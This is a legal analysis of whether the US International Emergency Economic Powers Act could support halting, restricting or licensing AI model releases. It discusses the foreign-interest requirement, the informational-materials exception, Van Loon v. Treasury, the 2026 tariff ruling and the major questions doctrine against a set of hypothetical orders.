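# Emergency economic powers and the informational-materials exception as limits on halting AI releases

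## How the International Emergency Economic Powers Act works

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 United States law that lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, block or regulate economic dealings that have a foreign element. It is the legal basis for most American sanctions, including frozen bank accounts and bans on trade with particular governments, companies or people. Presidents first used it against foreign states and later against terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers. Its terms are broad enough to raise the newer question of whether the president can use it to stop the release of an AI model that the government thinks is too dangerous.

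LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal research institute, ranks eleven groups of existing government powers by how useful they might be for controlling the most capable AI systems. IEEPA comes third, behind the Defense Production Act (a Korean War law on industrial production) and export controls. The memorandum concludes that existing law could not support a full system of tracking and licensing, though individual powers might support parts of one. It does not predict how any of them would fare in court, because too much would depend on how the government drafted the order.

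### Origins

Congress wrote IEEPA to fix problems with an earlier law. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, traces IEEPA to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave the president wartime control over foreign exchange and similar dealings. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on the 1917 law to suspend business at every bank in the country for four days, although the United States was not at war and the transactions were mostly domestic. Congress ratified the move three days later and extended the power to any national emergency the president declared.

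Later presidents could reuse an earlier emergency for a new purpose. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited American companies' investment abroad by citing an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea. In 1977 a House committee called the 1917 law "essentially an unlimited grant of authority".

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set the procedure for declaring, renewing and ending emergencies. A year later it passed IEEPA, which granted a narrower set of economic powers for peacetime. The committee that drafted IEEPA wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief", but Casey and colleagues found that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade.

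### From threat to penalty

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that has its source at least in "substantial part" outside the United States. The president may use the powers only against that threat. A new threat needs a new declaration, which on paper prevents a president from using an old emergency to address a new threat, as Johnson did in 1968.

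The president then declares the emergency by signing a proclamation or executive order, sending it to Congress and publishing it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. No agency has to investigate or make findings of fact beforehand. The emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before that date, according to a presidential message in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

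Renewal is usually a formality. The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage, and the president extended it for another year on 3 November 2026 (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). Occasionally an emergency lapses. One declared in May 2020 concerned foreign equipment in the electricity grid, and the Brennan Center's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, records no formal continuation or termination of it. In August 2026 the president declared another emergency on the same subject (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

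Congress can end an emergency, but only with great difficulty. The 1976 law let the two chambers end one with a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled mechanisms of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency.

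As a result, declarations have accumulated. In an update to its report, the Congressional Research Service (2024) counted 77 emergencies invoking IEEPA as of 1 September 2025, 46 of them still in force. The Brennan Center lists two more from January 2026, on Venezuelan oil revenue and on Cuba, and the August electricity order brings the total to at least 80. Some of the 46 may have lapsed since, so any count of those in force today is approximate.

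A president worried about AI might therefore be able to use an existing emergency declaration. The Brennan Center's list includes an emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015 and renewed in March 2026, and one over foreign technology in communications networks, declared in 2019 and renewed in May 2026. Donald Trump based his August 2020 orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat on the 2019 declaration. A danger from a new AI model could count as part of an existing threat or as a "new" one, depending on how the president had described each.

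A declared emergency restricts people only when an executive order invokes IEEPA and forbids or limits some class of dealings. The same order often declares the emergency. An emergency can remain in force after restrictions based on it end. The Supreme Court struck down the president's tariffs in February 2026, and a month later he renewed the trade-deficit emergency he had used to justify many of them.

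Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before issuing the order. The president must then immediately send Congress a report explaining the threat, the measures, why they are needed and which countries they target, and update it at least every six months. The chapter gives Congress no power to reject the report.

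The president then delegates these powers to a department, normally the Treasury or Commerce. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most sanctions. It writes regulations that define which dealings are forbidden, then issues licences that allow some of them, either for everyone in a category or for a single applicant. The government can also demand records and sworn reports about any dealing the Act covers, before or after it takes place.

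Separately from its role under IEEPA, Commerce runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. These controls are permanent and don't require a national emergency, although presidents several times used IEEPA emergencies to keep the export regulations in force when an older export statute had expired. When Commerce tells an AI company to stop sending something abroad, the limits on its authority depend on which law it is using.

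Anyone who breaks an IEEPA order faces a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the dollar figure in the Federal Register (2025). Agencies kept the 2025 amounts in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data needed for the usual inflation adjustment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. The transaction-based limit matters more for a developer with large customers, because a forbidden contract worth $50 million could bring a penalty of $100 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

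If a company breaks an obligation by complying with an order, the Act releases it from that obligation to the extent of its compliance. For example, a developer that cut off a paying customer because the government told it to would have a defence if the customer sued.

### What the president may do, and to what

The main grant of power is § 1702(a)(1)(B), a single long clause with three parts. The first lists what the president may do: investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit, and also block a dealing during an investigation. The second lists the dealings these powers cover, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting, and ends with catch-alls such as "transactions involving". The third limits the powers to property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". Either the person dealing or the property must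 also be subject to US jurisdiction.

An order to stop an AI release would need three things: a verb from the statute, such as "prohibit"; a dealing, such as exporting or using; and property in the release in which a foreigner has an interest. Courts read the verbs closely. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports but, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted, it does not specifically authorise tariffs, and courts struck down the tariffs imposed under it.

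Subparagraph (A), which comes before the clause, covers foreign exchange, bank payments in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the import or export of currency and securities. Subparagraph (C), which follows it, allows the President to confiscate foreign property, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States.

Section 1702(b) then takes four things out of the president's hands. The authority does not stretch to regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly":

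- personal communications that transfer nothing of value;
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering, unless the president makes one of three findings, for example that they would endanger American forces;
- imports and exports of information or "informational materials" in any format, apart from certain exports that other laws control;
- transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as paying for a hotel or carrying luggage.

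The third of these, the informational-materials exception, is the obvious obstacle to using IEEPA against software that produces text. All four exceptions limit only the authority that § 1702 grants, so they do not bind a president acting under another statute.

### How a target can go to court

IEEPA gives the target of an order no right to sue, so a developer who wants to challenge one has to rely on another source of law. The act's only provision on judicial review, § 1702(c), lets the government show classified evidence to the judge in private, without the other side present, and states that it creates no right to review.

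A developer challenging an order would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Under the act, a court can set aside an agency's action that is arbitrary, breaks the required procedure, violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress allowed. The act applies to agencies but not to the president, so the developer would sue Commerce or the Treasury over the rule or instruction that carries out the order. The developer can also ask the court directly to stop officials from enforcing an order that exceeds the statute. In making that argument, the developer would accept the emergency for the sake of the case but deny that Congress granted this particular power.

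Arguing that a measure exceeds the statute has a much better record than challenging the emergency itself. In *One Emergency After Another*, a critical essay on presidential emergency powers, Diamond (2026) notes that courts often treat challenges to a declaration as "political questions" and refuse to decide them. Courts are much more willing to consider whether a measure exceeds the statute. The Supreme Court struck down both the 2026 tariffs and Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt, which rested on a different emergency law, on that ground.

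Diamond wants judges to go further and take a "harder look" at whether the stated emergency is genuine. Some judges seem willing to do so. One blocked a deployment of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding the president's reasons detached from the facts, and five courts halted an attempt to stop offshore wind construction despite the government's appeal to national security. However, none of those disputes depended on IEEPA, and courts usually defer when they review an agency's reasons. A developer would therefore do better to argue that the Act does not cover what the government has done than to rest its case on the claim that its model is safe.

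Speed matters too. A lawsuit can take years, and a leading AI model may be out of date within months. The developer would therefore ask at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the government's measure while the case goes on. It has to show four things:

1. It is likely to win the case.
2. Without the injunction it will probably suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair.
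3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
4. An injunction would serve the public interest.

When a court considers a preliminary injunction against the government, the balance of harms and the public interest largely merge into one question, because the government claims to speak for the public. National security carries the most weight on that question, and secret evidence could have the most influence there. A judge may think an order is probably unlawful and still leave it in place. When a judge does grant an injunction, the ruling on the law is a prediction of who will win, made quickly and on limited evidence, and later judges need not follow it. The best-known rulings on IEEPA and software, the TikTok and WeChat injunctions of 2020, are preliminary rulings of this kind.

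### Five orders to test

The effect of an order depends on how a developer releases its model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Together with the model's architecture, the design of its network, they are enough to run it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access, so customers send requests through an app or a program and get answers without receiving a copy of the model. A developer can switch off remote access in minutes, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

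Suppose an American company has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and officials want to act before its release. They might draft four of the five hypothetical orders below. The fifth deals with a similar model from a foreign company. Later sections apply the orders where relevant.

| Test order | What it would forbid or require | What it would leave alone |
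|---|---|---|
| Total halt | The American developer may release the model to nobody, at home or abroad, in any form | The developer's own internal use |
| Foreign-access ban | The developer may not serve foreign persons | Service to Americans |
| Weights ban | The developer may not publish the weights | Remote access, for Americans and foreigners alike |
| Testing condition | The developer may serve foreign customers only after the government has tested the model | Service to Americans, with or without a test |
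| Import ban | Nobody may offer the foreign developer's model in the United States | The foreign developer's business elsewhere |

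## What makes an AI transaction foreign enough for the Act

IEEPA requires two separate foreign connections. Under § 1701, the threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States. Under § 1702, the order must apply to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order can meet one requirement and fail the other. If the president fears hackers in Russia and responds by forbidding an Ohio company to sell software to its neighbours, the order meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the sale involves no foreign interest.

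Congress deliberately left purely domestic transactions outside IEEPA. The House committee that drafted it had Roosevelt's bank closures in mind when it listed such transactions among the things the Act would not cover. A company that trains a model in California and sells it in Texas looks domestic, so to use the Act, the government would have to find a foreign element in both the threat and the transaction.

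### Where the threat comes from

The most detailed recent reading of § 1701 comes from a tariff case. In 2025 the president put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, saying those countries had failed to stop drug traffickers and other criminals. Three judges of the U.S. Court of International Trade struck the tariffs down in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). They found four conditions in § 1701. The threat must be substantially foreign, it must be "unusual and extraordinary," the president must have declared an emergency over it, and the measure must "deal with" it.

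The court rejected the government's argument that whether a measure met the statutory standard was a political question judges could never review. It relied mainly on the wording of section 1701. Some statutes give the president a power whenever he "finds" or "determines" that something is so, and judges then leave the finding alone. Section 1701 has no such words, so the court treated it as an ordinary limit that judges can interpret.

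The court still left the president a lot of discretion. It would not review whether an emergency was genuine or whether a threat was worth dealing with. It also left undecided whether the trade deficit, the president's reason for a separate set of worldwide tariffs, was "unusual and extraordinary". A president who declared that foreign hackers using American AI threatened the country would probably not have to prove it.

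The trafficking tariffs failed on the fourth condition. The court held that to "deal with" a problem, a measure needs a direct link to it, as a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. Duties on lawful Canadian goods do nothing directly about Canadian criminals. The government argued that the tariffs put pressure on the three countries to act, but the judges answered that officials could defend almost any use of IEEPA as pressure. The government also suggested that the tariffs would deter smugglers who hide drugs in ordinary cargo, but the court found no basis for this in the orders. The president's description of the threat therefore matters a great deal, because his lawyers may not be able to improve it later.

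This holding's authority is uncertain. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), the Federal Circuit agreed that IEEPA did not authorise the tariffs, but the U.S. government (2025) still argued in its Supreme Court brief that the trafficking tariffs did "deal with" the emergencies. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, summarised in the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*, struck down all the IEEPA tariffs on grounds that did not depend on the meaning of "deal with". A federal district court hearing an AI developer's case could follow the trade court's reading or reject it.

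There is a good argument against the view that leverage never counts. Sanctions usually work by pressure. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the Iranian hostage crisis, the Supreme Court described frozen foreign assets as a "bargaining chip" for the president. Freezing a bank deposit helps free a hostage only by giving the other side a reason to negotiate. If leverage never counts, much of what presidents have done under the Act since 1979 is doubtful. A Just Security critique of the trade court's ruling also stresses how broadly Congress worded the Act, and notes that an appeals court upheld Richard Nixon's 1971 tariffs under identical language in the older law.

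The first difficulty for an AI order is that an American company made the model the government fears. The government would answer that the source of the threat is whoever would misuse the model. It has a precedent in the emergencies that kept the export regulations in force. The emergency George W. Bush declared in 2001 concerned foreign parties' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, and later presidents kept renewing it. The 2015 cyber emergency might also work, since it concerns malicious activity carried out or directed by people substantially outside the United States, which would include a hacker in Moscow using an American model.

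The argument gets weaker the less the feared harm comes from abroad. Officials might worry that an American teenager will use the model to attack a hospital, or that the model will act in ways its developer did not intend. Neither danger is mainly foreign. In practice the danger would probably be both foreign and domestic, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to criminals everywhere. The Act requires only that a substantial part of the threat come from abroad, and a court that defers to the president's assessment of a threat would probably accept his account of how much of it is foreign.

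If a court did apply the "deal with" condition, it would treat the test orders differently. A foreign-access ban directly keeps the model away from foreign hackers. So does a weights ban, because anyone, including foreign hackers, can download published weights. A testing requirement meets the condition if the test measures the declared danger. An order that cited foreign hacking but required a review of the model's political opinions would not meet it.

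A total halt also keeps the model from foreigners, but most of its burden may fall on Americans. The government would have to explain why cutting off foreign customers wasn't enough, perhaps by showing that foreign hackers can easily pose as American customers. If the president's real aim was to get China to agree to stop a release of its own, the order would be the same kind of leverage the trade court rejected.

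### What counts as a foreign interest

Even if the threat is foreign enough, the order must still involve property in which a foreigner "has any interest", a phrase courts have usually read broadly.

In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold rules that kept most American tourists out of Cuba. The Treasury had forbidden any transaction involving property in which Cuba or a Cuban had "any interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Paying a hotel bill in Havana is such a transaction. The government wanted to deny Cuba hard currency, and the Court deferred to its judgment on foreign policy.

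The case arose under the Trading with the Enemy Act, though the Court described the powers in IEEPA as essentially the same. The case is a limited guide to what counts as an interest. The sweeping phrase comes from the Treasury's regulation, while Congress wrote only "any interest". The main statutory dispute was whether a 1977 clause had preserved the president's older powers over Cuba. The Court did not need to decide how remote a foreigner's interest could be, because Cuban hotels plainly had an interest in being paid.

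In December 2001 the Treasury froze the accounts of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, while investigating whether the charity had supported terrorism. The charity replied that it was an American corporation and owned all its property, so no foreigner had an interest in any of it. In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. Paul H. O'neill*, Easterbrook (2002), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, accepted part of this argument. Two of the charity's three directors were foreign, but he held that neither foreign directors nor foreign shareholders make an American company foreign.

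He rejected the rest. He wrote that the beneficial interest is what counts, meaning who benefits from the property, whatever name is on the title. Suppose Osama bin Laden had put his money into an Illinois trust run by an American bank, with instructions to buy weapons for al-Qaeda. The bank would be the legal owner, but bin Laden would plainly have an interest. Global Relief spent its money abroad for the benefit of non-citizens, and that was enough to bring its funds within the Act.

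Easterbrook added that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze, and left the evidence about the charity to the lower court. Richard Cudahy, another judge on the panel, agreed with the result but warned that the idea of an "interest" might be "tenuous" in some cases and would need care. That warning might matter for an American AI company that does ordinary business with foreigners.

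The main limit on the broad reading comes from *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a 2024 ruling about software. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency "mixer", which pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and OFAC put it on the sanctions list in 2022. Users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that OFAC had gone beyond the Act.

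The dispute was about Tornado Cash's "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on a blockchain. More than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to update or delete some of these programs. Nobody controlled those programs or could shut anyone out of them. IEEPA does not define "property", so the court consulted dictionaries from around 1977. As the property-law blog inversecondemnation (2024) recounts, the court concluded that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership requires at least some control. The court also observed, in a passage that the technology writer White reproduces, that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from retrieving their assets.

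OFAC's own definition of property, a long list that includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", didn't help its case. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court found that everything on the list was something a person could own or have rights in. The court also interpreted the statute for itself. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, describes the court's reliance on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Treasury's broad wording therefore carries less authority now than it did in 1984.

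The ruling is narrow in other ways. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department's Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* notes that the court did not reach the Act's other elements because the programs were not property. It therefore left open what an "interest" is. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says the reasoning seems not to protect a network whose operators keep some control over it. Code that its developers can upgrade may also fall back within OFAC's reach, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*. Courts outside the Fifth Circuit don't have to follow the decision, including those in California, where most large American AI developers are based. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

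### An American developer's foreign connections

*Van Loon* is little help to a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers. The weights are property because the developer controls them and can exclude anyone from them. The question is whether any foreigner has an interest in them or in something else the order would cover. A large American AI company has many foreign connections, but most would support only a narrow order.

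The government's best argument rests on foreign customers. A company in Germany that pays for access to a model has a contract, and a contract is property. In its brief in *Global Relief Fund. v. Snow*, a later stage of the charity's case, the Justice Department pointed out that OFAC's regulations for individual sanctions programmes define both "property" and "interest". Such definitions commonly include contracts and services. On that basis, the president could forbid the developer to serve the German company, or allow it only after a government test. The foreign-access ban and the testing condition are therefore probably foreign enough for the Act. The government's case is slightly weaker for a free user, who pays nothing but has still agreed to terms of service and receives something useful.

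However, the German company has an interest only in its own contract, not in the weights or in the same developer's contract with a hospital in Ohio. The government would have to stretch Easterbrook's reasoning to argue that foreigners have a beneficial interest in the model because they benefit from it. He was worried about an enemy who hides his own money behind an American name. A foreign customer who buys answers from a model is not its hidden owner, just as a foreign airline passenger doesn't own part of the aeroplane.

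Some American AI companies have large foreign shareholders, as OpenAI does in the Japanese company SoftBank, but under ordinary company law shareholders own only their shares, and the company owns its assets. *Global Relief* leaves room to look past this separation when a foreigner really controls the company or takes the benefit of its property, but a passive minority investor does neither. Even for people on its sanctions list, the Treasury treats a company as blocked only when they together own at least half of it. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, the president could regulate almost any large, publicly traded American company, and the limit in § 1702 would mean very little.

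Foreign staff are an even weaker basis for applying IEEPA. A Canadian engineer at an American laboratory has an interest in her salary and perhaps in some shares. Her job may let her work with the weights, but it doesn't make her an owner of them. Her presence matters more under export controls, which come from a different statute. As LawAI explains, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export under those rules. Under IEEPA, the government would still have to identify property in which she had an interest, and an order based on her pay or shares would not extend to customers.

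The government has a stronger case when a developer runs its model in a foreign company's data centre abroad. The foreign company has an interest in the building, the machines and the lease, and sending a copy of the weights there is an export in the everyday sense. The president could probably forbid the arrangement, but the developer could then move the work to American-owned servers in Virginia and keep serving Americans.

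A total halt is the hardest order to defend on the foreign-interest test because it covers a model that an American company owns, runs on American servers and offers to American customers. Each foreign connection might let the government prohibit one part of the business, but none makes a sale between two Americans foreign. The government could argue that a determined foreigner will get access through an American account. That would be a reason to fear the release, but it would not give any foreigner an interest in sales to customers who really are American. The government could still order the developer to refuse accounts that it knows foreigners are using.

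### Weights that anyone can download

A ban on publishing model weights has a timing problem. Before publication, the developer alone controls the weights, so they are clearly property, but it is hard to find a foreigner with an interest in them. Foreigners get the weights only when the developer publishes them, which is what the ban would forbid.

The government would reply that sanctions always work this way. An embargo stops American goods before they reach the foreign buyer, and the Treasury's definitions cover future and contingent interests as well as present ones. This is a serious argument, but a normal embargo involves a buyer who has ordered the goods, or at least a known destination, and a public download page has neither. The developer offers the file to everybody, and some of the people who download it will be foreign. A court could decide that this is enough, because an offer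 to the whole world includes foreigners. It could also decide that a foreigner who might later download the file doesn't yet have "any interest" in it.

In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, observes that using open-source code does not require a transaction, so restrictions on inbound and outbound investment can miss it. IEEPA is broader than an investment rule because it also covers a "transfer", a "use" and an "exportation". The government could therefore still have a case without a sale, but it would lack the contract that makes a foreign customer's interest easy to show.

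After publication, copies of the weights are on machines all over the world, and the developer cannot recall them or stop people from sharing them. This resembles Tornado Cash, so a developer could cite *Van Loon* to argue that the published model is no longer anyone's property.

The comparison is imperfect because the Tornado Cash programs were permanent and beyond anyone's control, while each copy of a model's weights sits on a machine whose owner can change it, delete it or refuse to share it. Each copy therefore looks ownable, even if the model in general does not. The developer may also keep legal rights. Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses, and the right to sue violators is a kind of control, though a weak one against an anonymous user in another country. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training process rather than a human author sets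 the numbers.

*Van Loon* might defeat an order blocking a published model itself, at least in the Fifth Circuit. It would be less of an obstacle to an order aimed at things people still control. The government could order the developer to stop posting updates or an American website to take down its copy, provided it could show a foreign interest in those cases too. Neither order would affect a copy already on a laptop in Berlin. To keep a dangerous model from foreign hackers, officials have to ban release of the weights before the developer publishes them.

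### Foreign models in the United States

The foreign element is much easier to show for the import ban. If a Chinese company sells access to its model in the United States, the company owns the model and is a party to every sale. The threat also has a foreign source if officials fear that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on Americans or interfere with their systems.

The government already has a procedure for such cases under Executive Order 13873, which Donald Trump signed in May 2019 to declare the emergency over foreign technology in communications networks. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit the purchase, import, installation or use of information and communications technology in the United States if it finds that a company under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" designed, made or supplied the technology, and that the transaction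 poses an unacceptable security risk. The order also repeats IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest and states that an interest in a contract to supply the technology counts.

Commerce's rules under the order name China and Russia among the adversaries, and since 2021 the rules have covered technology integral to AI. The department can review a single transaction or a whole class of them. It gives the companies an initial decision and a chance to respond or propose safeguards. It can then prohibit the transactions, allow them, or allow them with conditions.

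In June 2024 Commerce used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, its first ban of this kind on a named company. Antivirus software needs deep access to a customer's computer and receives constant updates. Commerce concluded that the Russian government could make Kaspersky misuse that access, and that the company's proposed safeguards would not remove the risk. New sales had to stop in July and updates in late September. Commerce did not ban some of Kaspersky's purely informational and educational services. The company wound down its American business, so no court ruled on how far the rules can go.

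The Kaspersky order is a close model for a ban on a chatbot that runs on servers in China. In both cases, the customer depends on a continuing service, the supplier may receive sensitive data, and a foreign government has power over the supplier. Commerce also showed that it could act against a class of products when it barred certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from internet-connected cars in January 2025. The obstacle to a ban on a foreign AI service would more likely be the informational-materials exception, which also hindered the 2020 orders against TikTok.

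The debate about Chinese AI became urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban importing AI technology from China, and several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek from government devices.

By late 2026 much of the worry was about American companies that build products on Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record (November 2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called this reliance a security risk that would take years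 to undo. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Those measures are much narrower than an import ban covering all customers.

Downloaded weights are also harder to restrict under the Act than a Chinese app. When an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the developer in China may provide no further service and have no way to see, change or switch off the copy. Commerce could argue that the developer keeps an interest through its copyright or licence. The company could answer that it alone controls the copy and that only the copy's origin is foreign. *Global Relief* supports the company, because the test in that case was who could control and use the property. *Van Loon* doesn't settle the point, because the Fifth Circuit never reached the question of foreign interest. Commerce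 would have a better case against new downloads from a Chinese company's website, where the foreign supplier is still part of the transaction.

### How far lawyers think the Act could stretch

LawAI's 2024 memorandum suggests that IEEPA could support a "partial licensing regime" if courts settle the open questions in the government's favour. For example, a foreign company might have to follow safety and security measures before selling a model or subscriptions in the United States, and an American laboratory might have to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The memorandum stresses the uncertainty about the exceptions for information and communications. It says less about the foreign interest, which is understandable because both examples involve a foreign buyer or seller.

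Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are much more sceptical. They argue that using IEEPA to put American companies through a mandatory review would stretch the law in a way that courts would probably not accept. They dismiss the idea in a couple of sentences and don't say which part of the Act would cause the problem. They wrote in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system that would give the government first access to models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had just held back its Mythos model from general release because of such abilities. Ball and Frazier prefer voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, two or three weeks before release. They say the plan's biggest uncertainty is whether companies would agree, but argue that companies have reasons to, such as avoiding blame for attacks that follow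 an untested release.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different orders. Ball and Frazier consider a review of American models before general release, which would cover sales between Americans. The foreign-interest requirement is a strong reason to think such a review would fail. LawAI's example of an American laboratory is essentially the testing condition, which does not restrict service to Americans. A foreign customer's contract provides the foreign interest the Act requires. The memorandum is older than both *Van Loon* and the tariff rulings, but neither removes that contract from the Act.

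The testing condition could still have a large effect on domestic releases. A developer that earns much of its money abroad might delay its American release until it had passed the test, to launch everywhere at once. The government would then get much of the review it could not order directly. A developer could challenge this as a pretext, because § 1701 forbids using the powers "for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat. It would need good evidence, such as officials' statements that the domestic release was the real target, since courts seldom question a president's stated reasons on national security.

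## Prohibiting, licensing and attaching conditions after the 2026 tariff ruling

Once a transaction has the foreign element the Act requires, the president may do to it only what the nine verbs in § 1702 allow. The leading case on those verbs is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the president's tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026. The ruling makes it harder to read new powers into the Act but leaves the power to ban foreign transactions almost unchanged.

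### Why "regulate" does not include tariffs

The president had put a 25 per cent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and a 10 per cent duty on most goods from China. He then added a duty of at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Several small businesses and twelve states sued. The government conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to argue that the words "regulate" and "importation" gave him that power.

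Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that "regulate" covers much of what governments do, but reasoned that it does not normally cover taxation and that a tariff is a tax. The government could not name any federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates trading in shares but cannot tax it. IEEPA also applies the word "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional. In the law's nearly fifty years, no earlier president had used it to impose a tariff.

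Roberts then looked at the verbs around "regulate", none of which is about raising money. He wrote that each gives the president a separate way to penalise foreigners or to control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". His examples were a 2001 ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a 1995 ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. The phrase "domestic actors" matters for AI because it covers American developers with foreign customers.

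Justice Elena Kagan made the same point by counting the powers in the statute. Its nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing give 99 combinations, and the 98 other than "regulate … importation" all let the president impose penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce. She thought that the phrase comfortably covers quotas and quarantines, but that a tariff would be "the odd man out".

The majority declined to say how far the power to regulate imports goes beyond that. A measure that no president has tried before and that relies only on the word "regulate" is therefore still open to challenge.

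### A ban matches the Act's words

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main dissent, thought it made little sense that under the majority's reading, as he understood it, the president could block all imports from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. He argued that if the Act allows the drastic measure, it must allow the milder one. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power from a ban because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury.

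Both sides of the tariff argument help a government that wants to ban an AI transaction. Kavanaugh took the power to ban for granted, and Roberts described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the Act. The Act's verbs also cover such bans without a strained reading. Stopping a developer from serving a customer in Germany would "prohibit" a transaction, and keeping a Chinese company's model off the American market would "prohibit" its importation or use. A ban on publishing weights would "prevent" their transfer or export.

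The verbs do nothing to cure a missing foreign interest, however, so a total halt is still weak where it reaches sales between Americans.

Officials might prefer something short of a ban, such as a cap on how many foreign customers a developer may serve. Kavanaugh warned in a footnote that Roberts's reasoning could threaten import quotas, which also depend on the word "regulate". The Court is unlikely to reject quotas, because six justices read the Act as allowing them. Kagan's opinion, which two other justices joined, gives quotas as an example of what the Act allows, and the three dissenters agree.

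### The major questions objection

A permanent licensing scheme for a whole industry is a harder case. Suppose the president barred American companies from selling foreigners access to an advanced model without a licence, in an order that had no end date and targeted no particular country. Developers would invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

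The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scheme would have vast economic and political significance.
2. The power is new, because no president has used the Act in this way.
3. The Act's wording is too general to count as clear authorisation.
4. The president therefore lacks the power, even if the words could be read to include it.

The first premise is easy to defend. In one earlier case the Court pointed to "billions of dollars in compliance costs", and a rule deciding which American models the rest of the world may use could easily cost that much. An order against one or two models is a smaller matter, so on this ground the government could defend the licence requirement it imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 more easily than a rule for the whole industry.

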